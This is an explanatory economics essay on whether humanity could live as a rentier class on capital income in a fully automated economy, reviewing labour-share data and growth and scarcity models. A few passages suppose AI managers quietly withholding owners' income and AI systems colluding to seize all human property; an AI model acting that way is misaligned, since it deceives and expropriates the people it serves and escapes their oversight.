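# Humanity as a rentier class living on the returns of an AI-run economy

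## What it would mean for humanity to live on capital income

A rentier is someone who lives on income from assets they own rather than from work, such as a landlord or a retired person with a portfolio of shares. Some economists and AI researchers have described a future in which all humans would live this way. AI and robots would do nearly all productive work, and humans would collect the dividends, interest and rent, either directly or as pensions that governments pay out of such income. People could become far richer than they are now even as their share of the world's output and wealth shrank. Writers disagree about whether this arrangement could last, and some of the disagreement comes from confusing quantities that have stayed close to each other in ordinary economies.

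### How income divides today

A bakery might have $500,000 left from a year's sales after paying for flour, electricity and other supplies. The bakers and shop staff receive $300,000 of it. The other $200,000 goes to the owners of the ovens, building and brand, who have to spend part of it replacing worn-out equipment. Across a whole economy, the fraction of total income paid for work is called the labour share, and the fraction paid to owners of assets is called the capital share. "Capital" here means everything productive besides labour, as it does in the economist Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*.

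The bakery's 60 to 40 split between labour and capital is a common rule of thumb for rich countries, but the current American split is closer to 53 to 47. Trammell puts the historical capital share in the developed world at between 20 and 40 per cent. The American labour share was 65 per cent in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, and still 63.9 per cent in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported a share of 53.0 per cent for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that starts in 1947.

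International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives an even lower figure of 49.6 per cent for the same quarter. That figure is employees' wages and benefits alone, divided by the income of the entire economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics looks at businesses outside farming and adds an estimate for the self-employed, assuming they earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because a self-employed plumber's takings pay for both the plumber's time and the van, and nobody records the two separately. The International Labour Organization's measure also includes the work income of the self-employed, as Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains. Worldwide, the labour share fell from 53.0 per cent in 2015 to 52.6 per cent in 2025, according to Roadblock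 Radio.

Pay can rise while labour's share of income falls. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American hourly compensation rose 1.0 per cent after inflation over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose 2.1 per cent, so workers earned slightly more but received a smaller share of what they produced. The rentier future is an extreme version of this pattern.

The same person can receive income from both labour and capital, as a nurse with a pension fund does. But most people cannot currently live on capital income alone before old age.

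### What changes when machines can do all the work

How well anyone could live on assets depends on their return, which is the income and gain in value over a year as a percentage of the price. If someone buys a flat for $200,000, earns $8,000 in rent after costs over the next year and sees the flat gain $2,000 in value, the return is 5 per cent.

Accumulable capital consists of productive assets that people can build in greater numbers, such as delivery vans, chips, robots and power plants. If vans earn high profits, firms order more, manufacturers build them, and the extra profit disappears. But nobody can add another parking space beside the gate of a football stadium, however many drivers want one, so the owner of an existing space can charge $40 on match days. That income is a scarcity rent, which an asset earns because its supply cannot expand to meet demand. Almost all capital today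 is accumulable, in Trammell's account, and natural resources receive only about 5 per cent of world income, or a good deal more if one counts urban land.

Full automation is a state in which every good has a machine-made version or close substitute, so human labour no longer limits output. Music at weddings is already roughly in this state, because a couple can play recordings instead of hiring a band. Some couples still pay for a band, and good musicians may earn well, but a shortage of musicians would not leave a wedding without music. Under full automation the same would be true of everything people buy, though some human jobs could remain. Trammell sets two conditions for full automation. Each good or service must have a machine-made alternative close enough that buyers do not shift their spending to the human-made kind as the machine-made kind becomes plentiful, and the machines must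 be abundant, not merely invented.

Until now, production has needed both tools and workers. A third hammer adds little for a person with two hands, so accumulating capital has tended to raise wages and lower the return on each further unit of capital. If machines can also do the worker's part, they stay useful as they multiply, and on Trammell's reasoning the share of income going to their owners climbs towards 100 per cent. This prediction from economic theory assumes that labour stops being a bottleneck. If even a few important goods still need people, the labour share could rise.

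### The labour share and the human share

It is tempting to conclude that if the labour share goes to zero, humanity's income does too. That conclusion needs a further premise about ownership. Call the fraction of total income or wealth that belongs to humans, whether they earn it by working or by owning, the human share. For income, write *L* for the labour share and *h* for the fraction of capital income that goes to humans. If only humans receive wages, then

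human share = *L* + (1 − *L*) × *h*

At present *h* is practically 1, because people own the companies that own most machines, sometimes indirectly through pension funds, foundations and governments. When *h* is 1, humans receive everything the machines earn, so the human share is 100 per cent whatever the value of *L*, even if it falls to zero.

The human share, *h*, falls only if someone or something else comes to own assets. The new owners could be AI systems, computer models of human brains, or companies that no human ultimately owns. Present law does not generally let an AI system own anything, so a drop in *h* would require either a change in the law or an arrangement with the same effect, such as a firm whose AI managers keep and reinvest the profits indefinitely.

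Wages currently guarantee humans about half of total income, regardless of who owns the machines, and full automation would remove that floor. Suppose that half of all capital income went to non-human owners. With the labour share at 53 per cent, humans would still receive 76.5 per cent of total income; with the labour share at zero, they would receive 50 per cent. If humans owned no capital at all, they would receive 53 per cent in the first case and nothing in the second. In a fully automated economy, the whole human share depends on *h*, the fraction of capital income that goes to humans.

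Transfers among humans do not change the human share. If a dictator seized every factory on Earth, the human share would still be 100 per cent, so it does not measure how most people are doing.

A falling human share does not imply that anyone gets poorer. The table uses round, invented numbers, in dollars of constant purchasing power, for a world of 8 billion people whose economy grows a thousandfold.

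| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output per year | $100 trillion | $100,000 trillion | 1,000 times as large |
| Income of all humans | $100 trillion | $10,000 trillion | 100 times as large |
| Income of the average person | $12,500 | $1,250,000 | 100 times as large |
| Human share of income | 100% | 10% | a tenth |
| Average person's share of income | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 80 billion | a tenth |

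An economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 234 years to expand a thousandfold, and one growing at 30 per cent takes about 26. Over those 26 years, human income in the table would grow by roughly 19 per cent a year, faster than any country has ever sustained, but its share of total income would steadily fall.

Whether the lost ground matters depends on what people want to buy. For goods that machines can mass-produce, the third row of the table is the relevant one. For things in fixed supply, the share matters, because richer bidders set the price. The economist Robin Hanson raised this worry in *Seek Peace, Not Values* with the example of sea views, which descendants who are rich by today's standards could still lose to others who are richer.

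### Where the picture comes from

*Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson 2009) compares living among highly capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. Hanson had asked a class of law and economics students what kind of robots they would like in the future, and most wanted them weak, short-lived and low in status. Two dozen participants in an AI workshop that same week would accept powerful robots but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were asking for the wrong thing. People who have to emigrate look for a country that wants their skills, sells good things cheaply and keeps theft and violence in check. They don't look for stupid and sickly inhabitants or study surveys of the inhabitants' values. Once robots become vastly more capable than people, the choice resembles picking a country to retire in, where the emigrant's skills no longer matter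 but respect for a foreigner's property still does. If the robots respect human property, Hanson argued, humanity's "retirement income" should buy it a comfortable place, though not a central one.

Hanson's argument deliberately relies almost entirely on law. *Seek Peace, Not Values* reduces the requirements to modest savings today and secure property rights in the future. Hanson later developed a detailed scenario like this for an economy of brain emulations.

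The phrase "a rentier class" for humanity as a whole comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who writes as Beren. He described this picture in order to dispute it, arguing that landed aristocrats also owned most of the capital when they entered the Industrial Revolution. A reader commenting on Trammell's essay uses Beren's argument to predict that the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero.

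The most cheerful version is that of Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, an essay from Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about the automation of all work as soon as possible and is recruiting engineers to do it. They expect wages to collapse, perhaps below what it takes to keep a person alive, and living standards to soar anyway, because wages are only one source of income. People also have investments, property and government transfers, and in a much richer world even a small holding of capital would probably pay for a comfortable retirement. (Trammell allows that wages might stay very high under full automation. The two views disagree about pay, but not about the labour share, since even a salary of a million dollars is a negligible fraction of a large enough economy.)

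Their model is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and citizens enjoy minimum pensions above $5,700 a month. The comparison is apt in one respect, because a small group lives very well on an economy that others operate. But Qatari citizens also control the police, the courts and the gas fields, and the migrants are no more capable than they are. Qatar is evidence that a rentier population can prosper while it controls the state, but it doesn't help us predict what happens when the workforce could run the state better than the rentiers can.

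Barnett and colleagues' argument also depends on transfers more than the word "rentier" suggests. They concede that people who enter full automation with negligible capital could be out of luck, perhaps even starve, and they rely on the welfare state to support them, at least in rich democracies. Someone whose state pension is funded by taxes on robot factories lives on capital income indirectly, without owning a factory. Humanity could be a rentier class collectively while most people held a vote and a pension entitlement instead of shares.

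### What a stable retirement needs

A retired teacher with a pension fund lives on the product of several numbers. Let *W* be the value of the teacher's assets, *r* the return, *m* the fraction of that return which the fund's managers pass on, and *e* the fraction left after taxes, fraud and seizure. The retirement works as long as the result covers the teacher's needs, *N*:

*W* × *r* × *m* × *e* ≥ *N*

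With $1,000,000 in assets, a 5 per cent return, 90 per cent passed on and 80 per cent of that surviving, the teacher has $36,000 a year. The same five conditions apply to a species:

- the assets that humans hold must still pay;
- humans must still own them;
- the income must be enough for human needs, at the prices of the time;
- the managers, who would now be AI systems, must pass the income on;
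- institutions must enforce the claims.

Because the terms multiply, a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. At a return of 50 per cent, $100,000 would give the teacher the same $36,000, which is the reason for the confidence in small holdings. But if any term is zero, the product is zero, whatever the rate of growth.

Stability requires all this to hold year after year, and humanity would be in a weaker position than the teacher. People who lose their savings today can often go back to work, or their children can. Under full automation they would have no wages to rebuild from, and Trammell expects that a family that spent down its capital could essentially never recover. Clients can also sue or dismiss a human fund manager, and another human can read the accounts. If AI systems ran the business and understood it far better than its owners did, the owners would have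 a harder time noticing that *m* had fallen.

Hanson's critics press hardest on the condition that property rights be enforced. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay that comes partly round to Hanson's view, starts from the test that a creature able to take a human's property would seem to gain by it whenever the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of anything the human would produce with it. Retired humans would produce very little that machines could not produce better, so their protection would depend almost entirely on the cost of stealing. Hanson holds that this can be enough. In *Retiring Humans*, a note on a talk to about 70 retired people, Hanson remarks that many of them attributed their own safety to the empathy of the young, and that people find it hard to appreciate the economic reasons for respecting property. AI systems would have such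 a reason to respect human property if they relied on one body of law to keep the peace among themselves and with humans. A reader's reply under the note identifies a weak point in this argument, which is that "human" is an easy line to draw, so AI systems could agree to rob all humans and still honour each other's property.

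## Growth models: rising human income and a vanishing share for labour

The prediction that wages will shrink to a negligible share of income comes from models of economic growth. Small changes to these models' assumptions lead to very different predictions, including some in which workers eventually receive almost all income.

### Why more capital has raised wages so far

Suppose a few families own all the wells in a desert and sell 100 barrels of water a day at $10 each. They then dig enough new wells to sell 200 barrels a day. If the price drops to $7, their combined daily income rises from $1,000 to $1,400. If it drops to $4, their income falls to $800 and most of the benefit goes to their customers. Their income falls only if the price drops by more than half when the quantity doubles.

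In a December 2025 essay, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that capital and labour have so far been what economists call gross complements. While machines need workers, the return on machines falls faster than their number grows, and wages rise. If capital and labour were gross substitutes, accumulating capital would raise its share of income, because machines could stand in for workers. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that capital had long been a gross substitute for labour. Trammell and Patel disagree with him about the past, but think capital will probably become a gross substitute in the future.

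The evidence about the past mostly supports them. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Inventors also work mainly on saving labour, whereas one would expect them to concentrate on improving machines if machines and workers were interchangeable. A firm with 100 workers and 1,000 robots doing the same job would gain ten times as much from making the robots 1 per cent more efficient as from doing the same for the workers. But all this evidence comes from economies that could not run without people, so we can learn little from it about machines that could do everything.

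### The production function

A production function is a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use the standard one, which in condensed notation is

*Y* = *A* × (*a* × *K*^p + *b* × *L*^p)^(1/p), with p = (σ − 1)/σ

*Y* is output, *K* the amount of capital, *L* the amount of labour (no longer the labour share) and *A* general productivity. As machines take over more tasks, the weight *a* rises and the weight *b* falls. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms swap one input for the other. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 5 per cent more machines per worker when σ is 0.5, and about 20 per cent more when σ is 2.

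If competition pays each input what one more unit of it would add to output, then

capital income ÷ labour income = (*a* ÷ *b*) × (*K* ÷ *L*)^p

More machines per worker reduce capital's share when σ is below 1 and p is negative, and increase it when σ is above 1 and p is positive. The table starts from a labour share of 60 per cent and holds the weights fixed.

| Machines per worker | Labour share if σ = 0.5 | Labour share if σ = 1 | Labour share if σ = 2 |
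|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | 75% | 60% | 51% |
| 10 times as many | 94% | 60% | 32% |
| 1,000 times as many | 99.9% | 60% | 4.5% |

In the last column, there are a thousand times as many machines and output is about 176 times as large. The wage is about 13 times as high, even though the labour share has dropped from 60 per cent to 4.5 per cent.

### Restrepo's model: wages tied to the price of compute

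Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from two premises. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing capacity (compute). For physical work, compute includes the energy and the machines it controls. If people prefer a human therapist, Restrepo models AI therapy as requiring a lot of compute, on the theory that enough of it could make up for the missing human touch. The second premise is that compute keeps growing without limit.

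Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price explodes. Supplementary work, perhaps crafts or hospitality, can stay at a fixed quantity or even disappear without stopping growth, though people would miss it if it were gone.

All bottleneck work is eventually automated in this model, although Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage may lead readers to expect people to prosper by specialising in whatever machines do least well. Suppose machines did everything except maintain power lines. As compute kept doubling, the fixed number of line workers would hold back the rest of the economy. At some point it would become profitable to divert some compute to automating power-line maintenance too.

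From then on, people and machines simply add up. If all work is bottleneck work,

output = *A* × (*Q* + *c* × *H*)

where *Q* is the stock of compute, *H* the number of workers, *c* the compute needed to replicate one worker, and *A* the output from one unit of compute. A worker is worth exactly the compute he or she saves, so the wage settles at *A* × *c*. If replicating an accountant takes compute that rents for $50 an hour, the accountant earns $50 an hour. A potter doing supplementary work that nobody has automated earns less than the compute cost of replacing a potter, since otherwise someone would automate the pottery. Wages stay positive but they stop following output, which now grows as fast as *Q*.

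The labour share is therefore *cH* ÷ (*Q* + *cH*), which tends to zero as compute grows. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and all the world's computers, on a 2023 estimate, at about 10²¹. On those numbers, eight billion brains had at least 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. Compute would have to double another 23 to 30 times to reach a hundred times the capacity of the brains, which would reduce the labour share to about 1 per cent. The share would fall to that level sooner if machines could do people's jobs with less computing than a brain uses.

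If an economy starts with an output of 100 and a wage bill of 60, and output grows by 20 per cent a year while the wage bill stays at 60, labour's share of output falls every year.

| Year | Output | Wage bill | Income from capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 249 | 60 | 189 | 24% |
| 10 | 619 | 60 | 559 | 9.7% |
| 20 | 3,834 | 60 | 3,774 | 1.6% |

Total wages have not fallen, and if people own all the capital, their combined income is 38 times what it was. People who own nothing are on average no better off than in year 0. Even if the wage bill grew by 10 per cent a year, the labour share would fall to about 10.5 per cent by year 20.

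Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could withdraw into a zone without AGI, produce as they used to, and earn the old wages. The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the workers in the zone also needed land and energy, they would have to outbid firms running on AGI, and wages could fall well below that level. So the result is compatible with the view of Barnett and colleagues, who expect that pay may drop below subsistence. Restrepo, however, thinks AGI would expand the supply of land and energy.

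The guarantee covers workers as a group, and some could lose badly. If compute is the limiting factor, automation proceeds gradually and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful and algorithms are the limiting factor, each breakthrough takes effect at once. When workers' last remaining task is automated, their pay then drops suddenly to the compute price, after a period in which their scarcity may have made them unusually well paid.

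### Korinek and Suh: wages that rise for ever, or collapse

Korinek and Suh had found a wider range of outcomes in March 2024. They rank tasks by complexity, preferably measured by the compute a machine needs for each, and assume that the limit of what machines can do advances exponentially. In their model σ stays below 1, so tasks never become substitutes for each other, but labour can still lose its scarcity. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this happens once machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or about 91 per cent. The remaining tasks are then too few to employ all workers, so some must do work that machines can also do, and the wage falls to the return on a unit of capital.

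Wages can fall late and fast. In an illustration with that much capital and a σ of 0.2, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent. Someone watching only wages would see no reason to worry until shortly before the collapse.

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios.

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Grow at roughly 2% a year |
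| Baseline AGI | None left after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | None left after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

Wages recover in the last scenario because owners keep building machines until labour is scarce again. When tasks never run out, the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to this accumulation of capital. With the simulations' parameters, capital can grow by 18 per cent a year in the long run. If the fraction of tasks reserved for people shrinks faster than that, wages collapse. If it shrinks by less than 9 per cent a year, wages grow for ever and labour keeps a stable share.

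In between, wages grow for ever and the labour share still vanishes: with human tasks shrinking by 10 per cent a year, wages grow by 16 per cent and output by 18. (Korinek and Suh's text has the labour share going to one in this range, but their own growth rates imply zero, so this is presumably a slip.)

Korinek and Suh point out that people do all their work with brains of finite capacity, which they offer as a reason to take seriously the bounded case, where machines eventually run out of tasks they can't do. The endless case, where such tasks never run out, is more plausible if societies choose to reserve jobs such as priest, judge or lawmaker for people after machines could do them. In one simulation, a government that wants the fastest wage growth starts holding automation back in year 14. Wages then grow exponentially instead of collapsing, but the country eventually gives up almost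 all the output it could have had. Workers would presumably be better off if the country kept that output and paid them from it, provided they could rely on the payments.

### When automation can finance itself

The models so far assume that somebody keeps paying for new machines. Part of that money now comes from workers' savings, so automation that destroyed wages too quickly could run short of funds. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when automation no longer depends on workers' savings. They add a third input, artificial labour, which does the work of people but which investors can own and multiply like capital. "Breakaway" occurs when savings from the income of capital and artificial labour cover the whole cost of maintaining the machines and automating further tasks.

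In an invented example, an automation programme costs 20 a year and owners save 30 per cent of their income. Out of a total income of 100, the owners receive 40 from capital and 20 from artificial labour, and human workers receive the other 40. The owners save 18, so they need another 2 from the workers. After more automation, the owners receive 39.2 from capital and 30 from artificial labour, and the workers receive 28.8. Output has fallen to 98, but the owners now save 20.8 and no longer need the workers' money. Edhan and Hellman prove more generally that automation can strengthen breakaway even while it lowers output, if it shifts enough income to the owners.

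Workers' growing poverty slows automation before breakaway, but not afterwards. Breakaway can happen well before full automation, while many tasks still need people.

Human pay need not fall after breakaway. In the model, adding artificial labour always lowers labour's share of income, but it raises human workers' total pay if human and artificial labour are weak enough substitutes. If capital receives 40 per cent of income, the elasticity of substitution must be below 2.5 for total human pay to rise.

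A job can also survive after machines become able to do most of its tasks. Edhan and Hellman count a job as human as long as at least one of its core tasks needs a person. If machines can do 95 per cent of tasks and every job has ten core tasks drawn at random, 40 per cent of jobs still need a person. At 99 per cent, about a tenth do. Average pay in the surviving jobs may hold steady or rise while their number falls to zero. The model does not predict when any of this would happen, because its saving rates and the required pace of automation are assumptions.

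### How fast the economy would grow

In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, growth settles at 18 per cent a year. When they also automate research, growth keeps accelerating until output becomes infinite at a finite date. This is best read as a sign that the equations leave out some limit that would take effect first. Restrepo also automates research and gets faster growth without an explosion, but only because he assumes that compute grows at a steady rate.

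Trammell shares the standard expectation that growth would speed up. If machines can build machines without needing workers, better designs make the whole stock of machines multiply faster. In a footnote added in January 2026, however, he doubts that this acceleration is assured. It might be slowed or even blocked by a process he calls "flying geese", in which, roughly, spending keeps moving to newly invented goods that nobody can yet produce in bulk. He knows of no one else who has modelled this possibility, and he thinks it is unlikely to hold growth back permanently.

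Slower growth would mainly postpone the fall in the labour share. With a constant wage bill and growth of 3 per cent a year, the share in the earlier example would take about 123 years, rather than 20, to reach 1.6 per cent. The delay matters because it would give people several working lifetimes to acquire assets.

### Could the labour share settle above zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but argues that a rising share need not reach 100 per cent. It could stop at 70 or 80 per cent. Albrecht argues that it would reach 100 only if machines were perfect substitutes for people or capital grew without bound.

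Capital can grow without bound only if investors always find another machine worth buying. Its return has to cover what savers demand for waiting, perhaps 3 per cent a year, plus the value the machine loses. The same progress that lets AI replace workers also makes last year's AI obsolete. If equipment loses 30 per cent of its value a year, the return has to stay above 33 per cent, however many machines already exist. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops and labour keeps a share.

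This is a good objection to treating a zero share as automatic, but the hurdle may be lower than it looks. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, a machine yields 50 per cent a year before depreciation. Raising their depreciation rate from 10 per cent to Albrecht's 30 per cent still leaves long-run growth at 8 per cent, down from 18. Also, unlike wear and tear, obsolescence happens because the same money buys a better machine. If machines stopped improving, this loss of value would stop and the hurdle would fall.

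Albrecht's other route needs the opposite correction, because he describes labour as worthless once machines are perfect substitutes, however little capital there is. In Restrepo's model, people still earn the value of the compute they save even when machines can replace them completely. Their share of income becomes negligible only when compute is vast relative to human labour. Both routes therefore depend on accumulation, and Albrecht is right that a permanent shortage of something else, such as land, could halt that accumulation.

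### Would people keep paying for human work?

Even with perfect machines, some customers may want a person. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that a mild preference of this kind could be enough to overturn the usual prediction. Let *K* and *L* now stand for the machine-made and human-made goods that each person consumes, and let

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^−*K*) + (1 − e^−*L*)

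where e is the constant 2.718. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods at most 1, so people could live well without any human work. But *K* can grow without limit while the supply of human work per person cannot. With *L* fixed at 1, labour receives 9 per cent of spending when *K* is 1, 52 per cent when *K* is 5, and 99 per cent when *K* is 10. Once people have nearly all the satisfaction that machines can give them, another doubling of machine-made goods is worth less to them than a concert ticket.

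If robots can build robots, a shortage of labour need not limit the production of capital, but labour could still be the scarce input to the goods and services people consume. Most growth models rule out this possibility by treating output as a single good that people can either consume or turn into machines.

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects a large "relational sector" in which the human being is part of what the customer buys, as with teachers, nurses and therapists. Farming employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent today. As food became cheap, people spent the money they saved on other things, and Imas expects the same when AI makes commodities cheap. He cites an estimate that more than three quarters of such historical shifts between sectors came from people wanting different things as they grew richer, and the rest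 from changes in relative prices. In an experiment Imas ran with Graelin Mandel, bidders valued a human-made art print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy, and an AI-generated print 21 per cent more. Imas concludes that the labour share may well fall but will not reach zero.

The experiment is evidence that buyers care who made a picture. It doesn't show how a very rich population would divide its whole budget between people and machines, including machines that don't exist yet. When Patel interviewed both economists together in 2026, Trammell imagined a Mongolian of the distant past making the same forecast. Seeing only horses, yurts, yogurt and singers, this person might have concluded that people would soon have enough of the first three and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead people invented more things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.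 Trammell expects this to continue, "though it could go either way".

Forethought's essay adds that human services take up the buyer's time. Most people would not ride a slow horse to work even if it were free, and a human performance could likewise lose its audience if machine-made entertainment became good enough. Some buyers may also never have enough of what machines provide. Someone who wants to live for thousands of years, or to create as many happy artificial minds as possible, could keep buying computing power long after other people's wants were satisfied.

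Saving further limits the labour share. Korinek and Suh's parameters imply that owners in a fully automated economy reinvest 56 per cent of output. If machines alone produce the new capital, the labour share could not exceed 44 per cent even if households spent their entire consumption budget on human services. In the interview, Patel makes the related point that human customers spend part of their income on machine-made goods, whereas the machine economy has no demand for human baristas. The size of the relational sector is limited by the spending of those who want human services, so it would shrink relative to the economy if AI systems came to own much of the capital.

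### The assumption that decides the outcome

These futures differ in an assumption that the desert wells example also contains, about how quickly machine-made things lose value as they become more abundant. Suppose the number of people stays fixed while the quantity of these things keeps doubling. If each unit's value, measured against an hour of human work, falls by less than half with each doubling, capital's share climbs towards 100 per cent. If it falls by more than half, spending moves to whatever people still supply, such as tasks no machine can perform or services customers want from a person. Full automation would eliminate those tasks, but customers could still want some services from a person.

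Computing is the closest thing to a test so far, and the results are mixed. The number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, according to Patel, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, so the value of each transistor has dropped even faster than their number has risen. But renting an Nvidia H100 AI chip cost more in 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had arrived and there was far more computing in total, because better AI models had given people more valuable uses for computing.

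Neither trend comes from an industry that runs without people. Trammell told Patel that workers across the whole supply chain still receive about half the value of American computers and electronics. Imas added that economists can't say which way the test will go because they lack data on how demand for most goods and services responds to price.

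## Models of scarcity: which assets would still pay their owners?

A capital share close to 100 per cent would not guarantee an income to everyone who owned capital. People own chips, company shares, farmland and oil wells, and some of these could pay very well while others paid almost nothing. According to an old argument, ordinary productive capital would be among the assets that paid little, because people can always make more of it.

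### Keynes and the end of the rentier

Keynes argued in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that owners of capital can charge interest only because capital is scarce, just as landowners can charge rent because land is scarce. Land may always be scarce, but he saw no inherent reason for capital to be. A country with full employment could keep building factories until a new one earned little more than the cost of its own wear. Owners would then receive enough to replace old equipment, plus something for risk and skilled management, but nothing for ownership itself. Keynes called this the "euthanasia of the rentier", hoped for it within one or two generations, and expected it to happen gradually.

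A shop with ten tailors shows the mechanism. A sewing machine costs $2,000 and loses $200 of its value each year. Each of the first ten machines adds $1,000 a year to the shop's revenue, a return of 40 per cent after depreciation. The eleventh is a spare that adds $200 a year, so its return is zero.

This depends on the shop having only ten tailors. Suppose instead that a robot's work for a year is enough to make half of another robot, with no human help. Hiring a robot for a year must then cost half the price of a new one. If it cost less, people would hire robots to build robots and sell them at a profit. After 10 per cent for wear, the owner earns 40 per cent a year, and a million more robots would not change that. Robot work could become a thousand times cheaper relative to haircuts, but new robots would become a thousand times cheaper too, and the percentage would stay the same. In symbols,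 if output is *A* × *K* and a fraction *d* of the capital wears out each year,

return = *A* − *d*

and the amount of capital, *K*, does not appear.

Keynes expected the earnings of equipment to fall until they roughly covered the cost of the labour that went into making it. If machines do that labour, the cost of a machine falls along with its earnings, so the earnings have no fixed level to fall towards. The 40 per cent return is measured in robots, however. If robots lost 10 per cent of their value relative to farmland every year, the return measured in farmland would be 26 per cent.

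Restrepo gets a related result for computing. Once compute can do all bottleneck work, its rental price settles at a constant instead of falling as compute grows. But Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given and doesn't model the cost of building it, so the result shows how much a unit of compute would earn but not an investor's percentage return.

Automation may have to be very nearly complete before Keynes's argument fails. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models 2,000 households in an economy where robots take over about 95 per cent of routine tasks and AI about 99 per cent of cognitive ones. In the simulation, people are still hard to replace in the remaining tasks and the return on ordinary capital falls to around zero, so Keynes's argument still holds for the owners of machines.

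### Chips and robots

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) gives an example for the European Union in which machines become able to do a further 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services. If firms can rent as much extra capital as they want at the world price, the yearly rental stays at 15.8 per cent of the capital's value and the stock grows by 23 per cent. If the stock cannot grow, the rental rises to 17.2 per cent. Existing owners therefore earn more from their equipment, by about 9 per cent, only if the stock is fixed.

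The rise in rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chips looks like a scarcity rent that would last until manufacturers caught up with demand. After that, chip owners, like robot owners, would earn only a return on money they have to keep reinvesting.

Owners of AI chips have to reinvest much of their income, because chips lose value quickly. Trammell cites an estimate that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, lose 30 per cent of their value a year, compared with a traditional rule of thumb of 5 to 10 per cent for capital in general. At that rate, $100,000 of GPUs would be worth about $17,000 after five years, while equipment that lost 5 per cent a year would be worth $77,000. Wossnig assumes 5 per cent for robots and 18 per cent for AI compute. The 18 per cent figure is an average across fast-ageing chips and data-centre buildings that last 15 to 30 years.

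GPUs can lose value quickly and still provide their owner with a good income. If they earn 50 per cent of their value each year and lose 30 per cent, the owner can set aside 30 for replacements and spend 20. An owner who spent all 50 would have almost no capital left after a decade.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models the obsolescence of old equipment and finds that a highly automated economy can have less physical capital than before, even though automation has made it more productive. The owners of the old equipment bear that loss, and they may not own its replacement.

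### Hardware or software?

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect the income from automated production to go to the owners of hardware rather than software. In their model, production combines physical action, which takes hardware such as robots and computers, with instructions, which come from people or AI, and neither is much use without the other. Once AI can supply every kind of instruction, human instructions are no longer essential. Hardware then becomes the bottleneck, because machines take time to build, while software can be copied almost instantly to any machine able to run it. Hardware's share of income tends to 100 per cent, and the shares of human work and AI software tend to zero.

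Suppose hardware and instructions each receive half of all income, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If instructions become 100 times as plentiful relative to hardware, hardware's share rises to 99 per cent. AI software's share may climb steeply before it falls, since output can expand quickly as long as AI has existing equipment to operate.

This result holds only if software keeps growing faster than hardware. In their baseline, Growiec and colleagues assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, so the shares would stop changing short of 100 per cent. Hardware is a bottleneck because it is the slowest essential input to expand, but people and machines can still make more of it, so most of its large share of income would be a return on reinvestment. The model leaves out land and energy, which could be even slower to expand.

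### Would AI developers keep their profits?

Growiec and colleagues also assume that each input is paid at least roughly according to its contribution to output. A company with a much better model than its rivals can charge more than that, provided it keeps the model secret and sells only access. Wossnig simulates this case and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about hardware and software. In the simulation, anyone can rent similar chips, so competition drives down their return, and the lasting profit goes to the model's owner.

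Wossnig assumes the AI owner takes a quarter of the value produced in the cognitive half of the economy, or about an eighth of total output. The share is larger if the owner's position strengthens as automation proceeds.

| Assumption | AI rent as a share of output |
|---|---|
| Constant markup | About an eighth |
| AI produces a growing part of total output | About a fifth |
| Markup rises with automation | About a quarter |
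| Both of these changes | Nearly half |

The sizes in this table follow from markups that Wossnig chose for illustration. The choice leans on an estimate that American firms' average markup over marginal cost rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to about 61 per cent in 2016, and other economists dispute how large that rise was. The leading AI companies were also still losing money when Wossnig wrote, so the rent is a prediction about a mature industry. (In the main version, foreign owners receive the rent and use it to buy up the country's other capital.)

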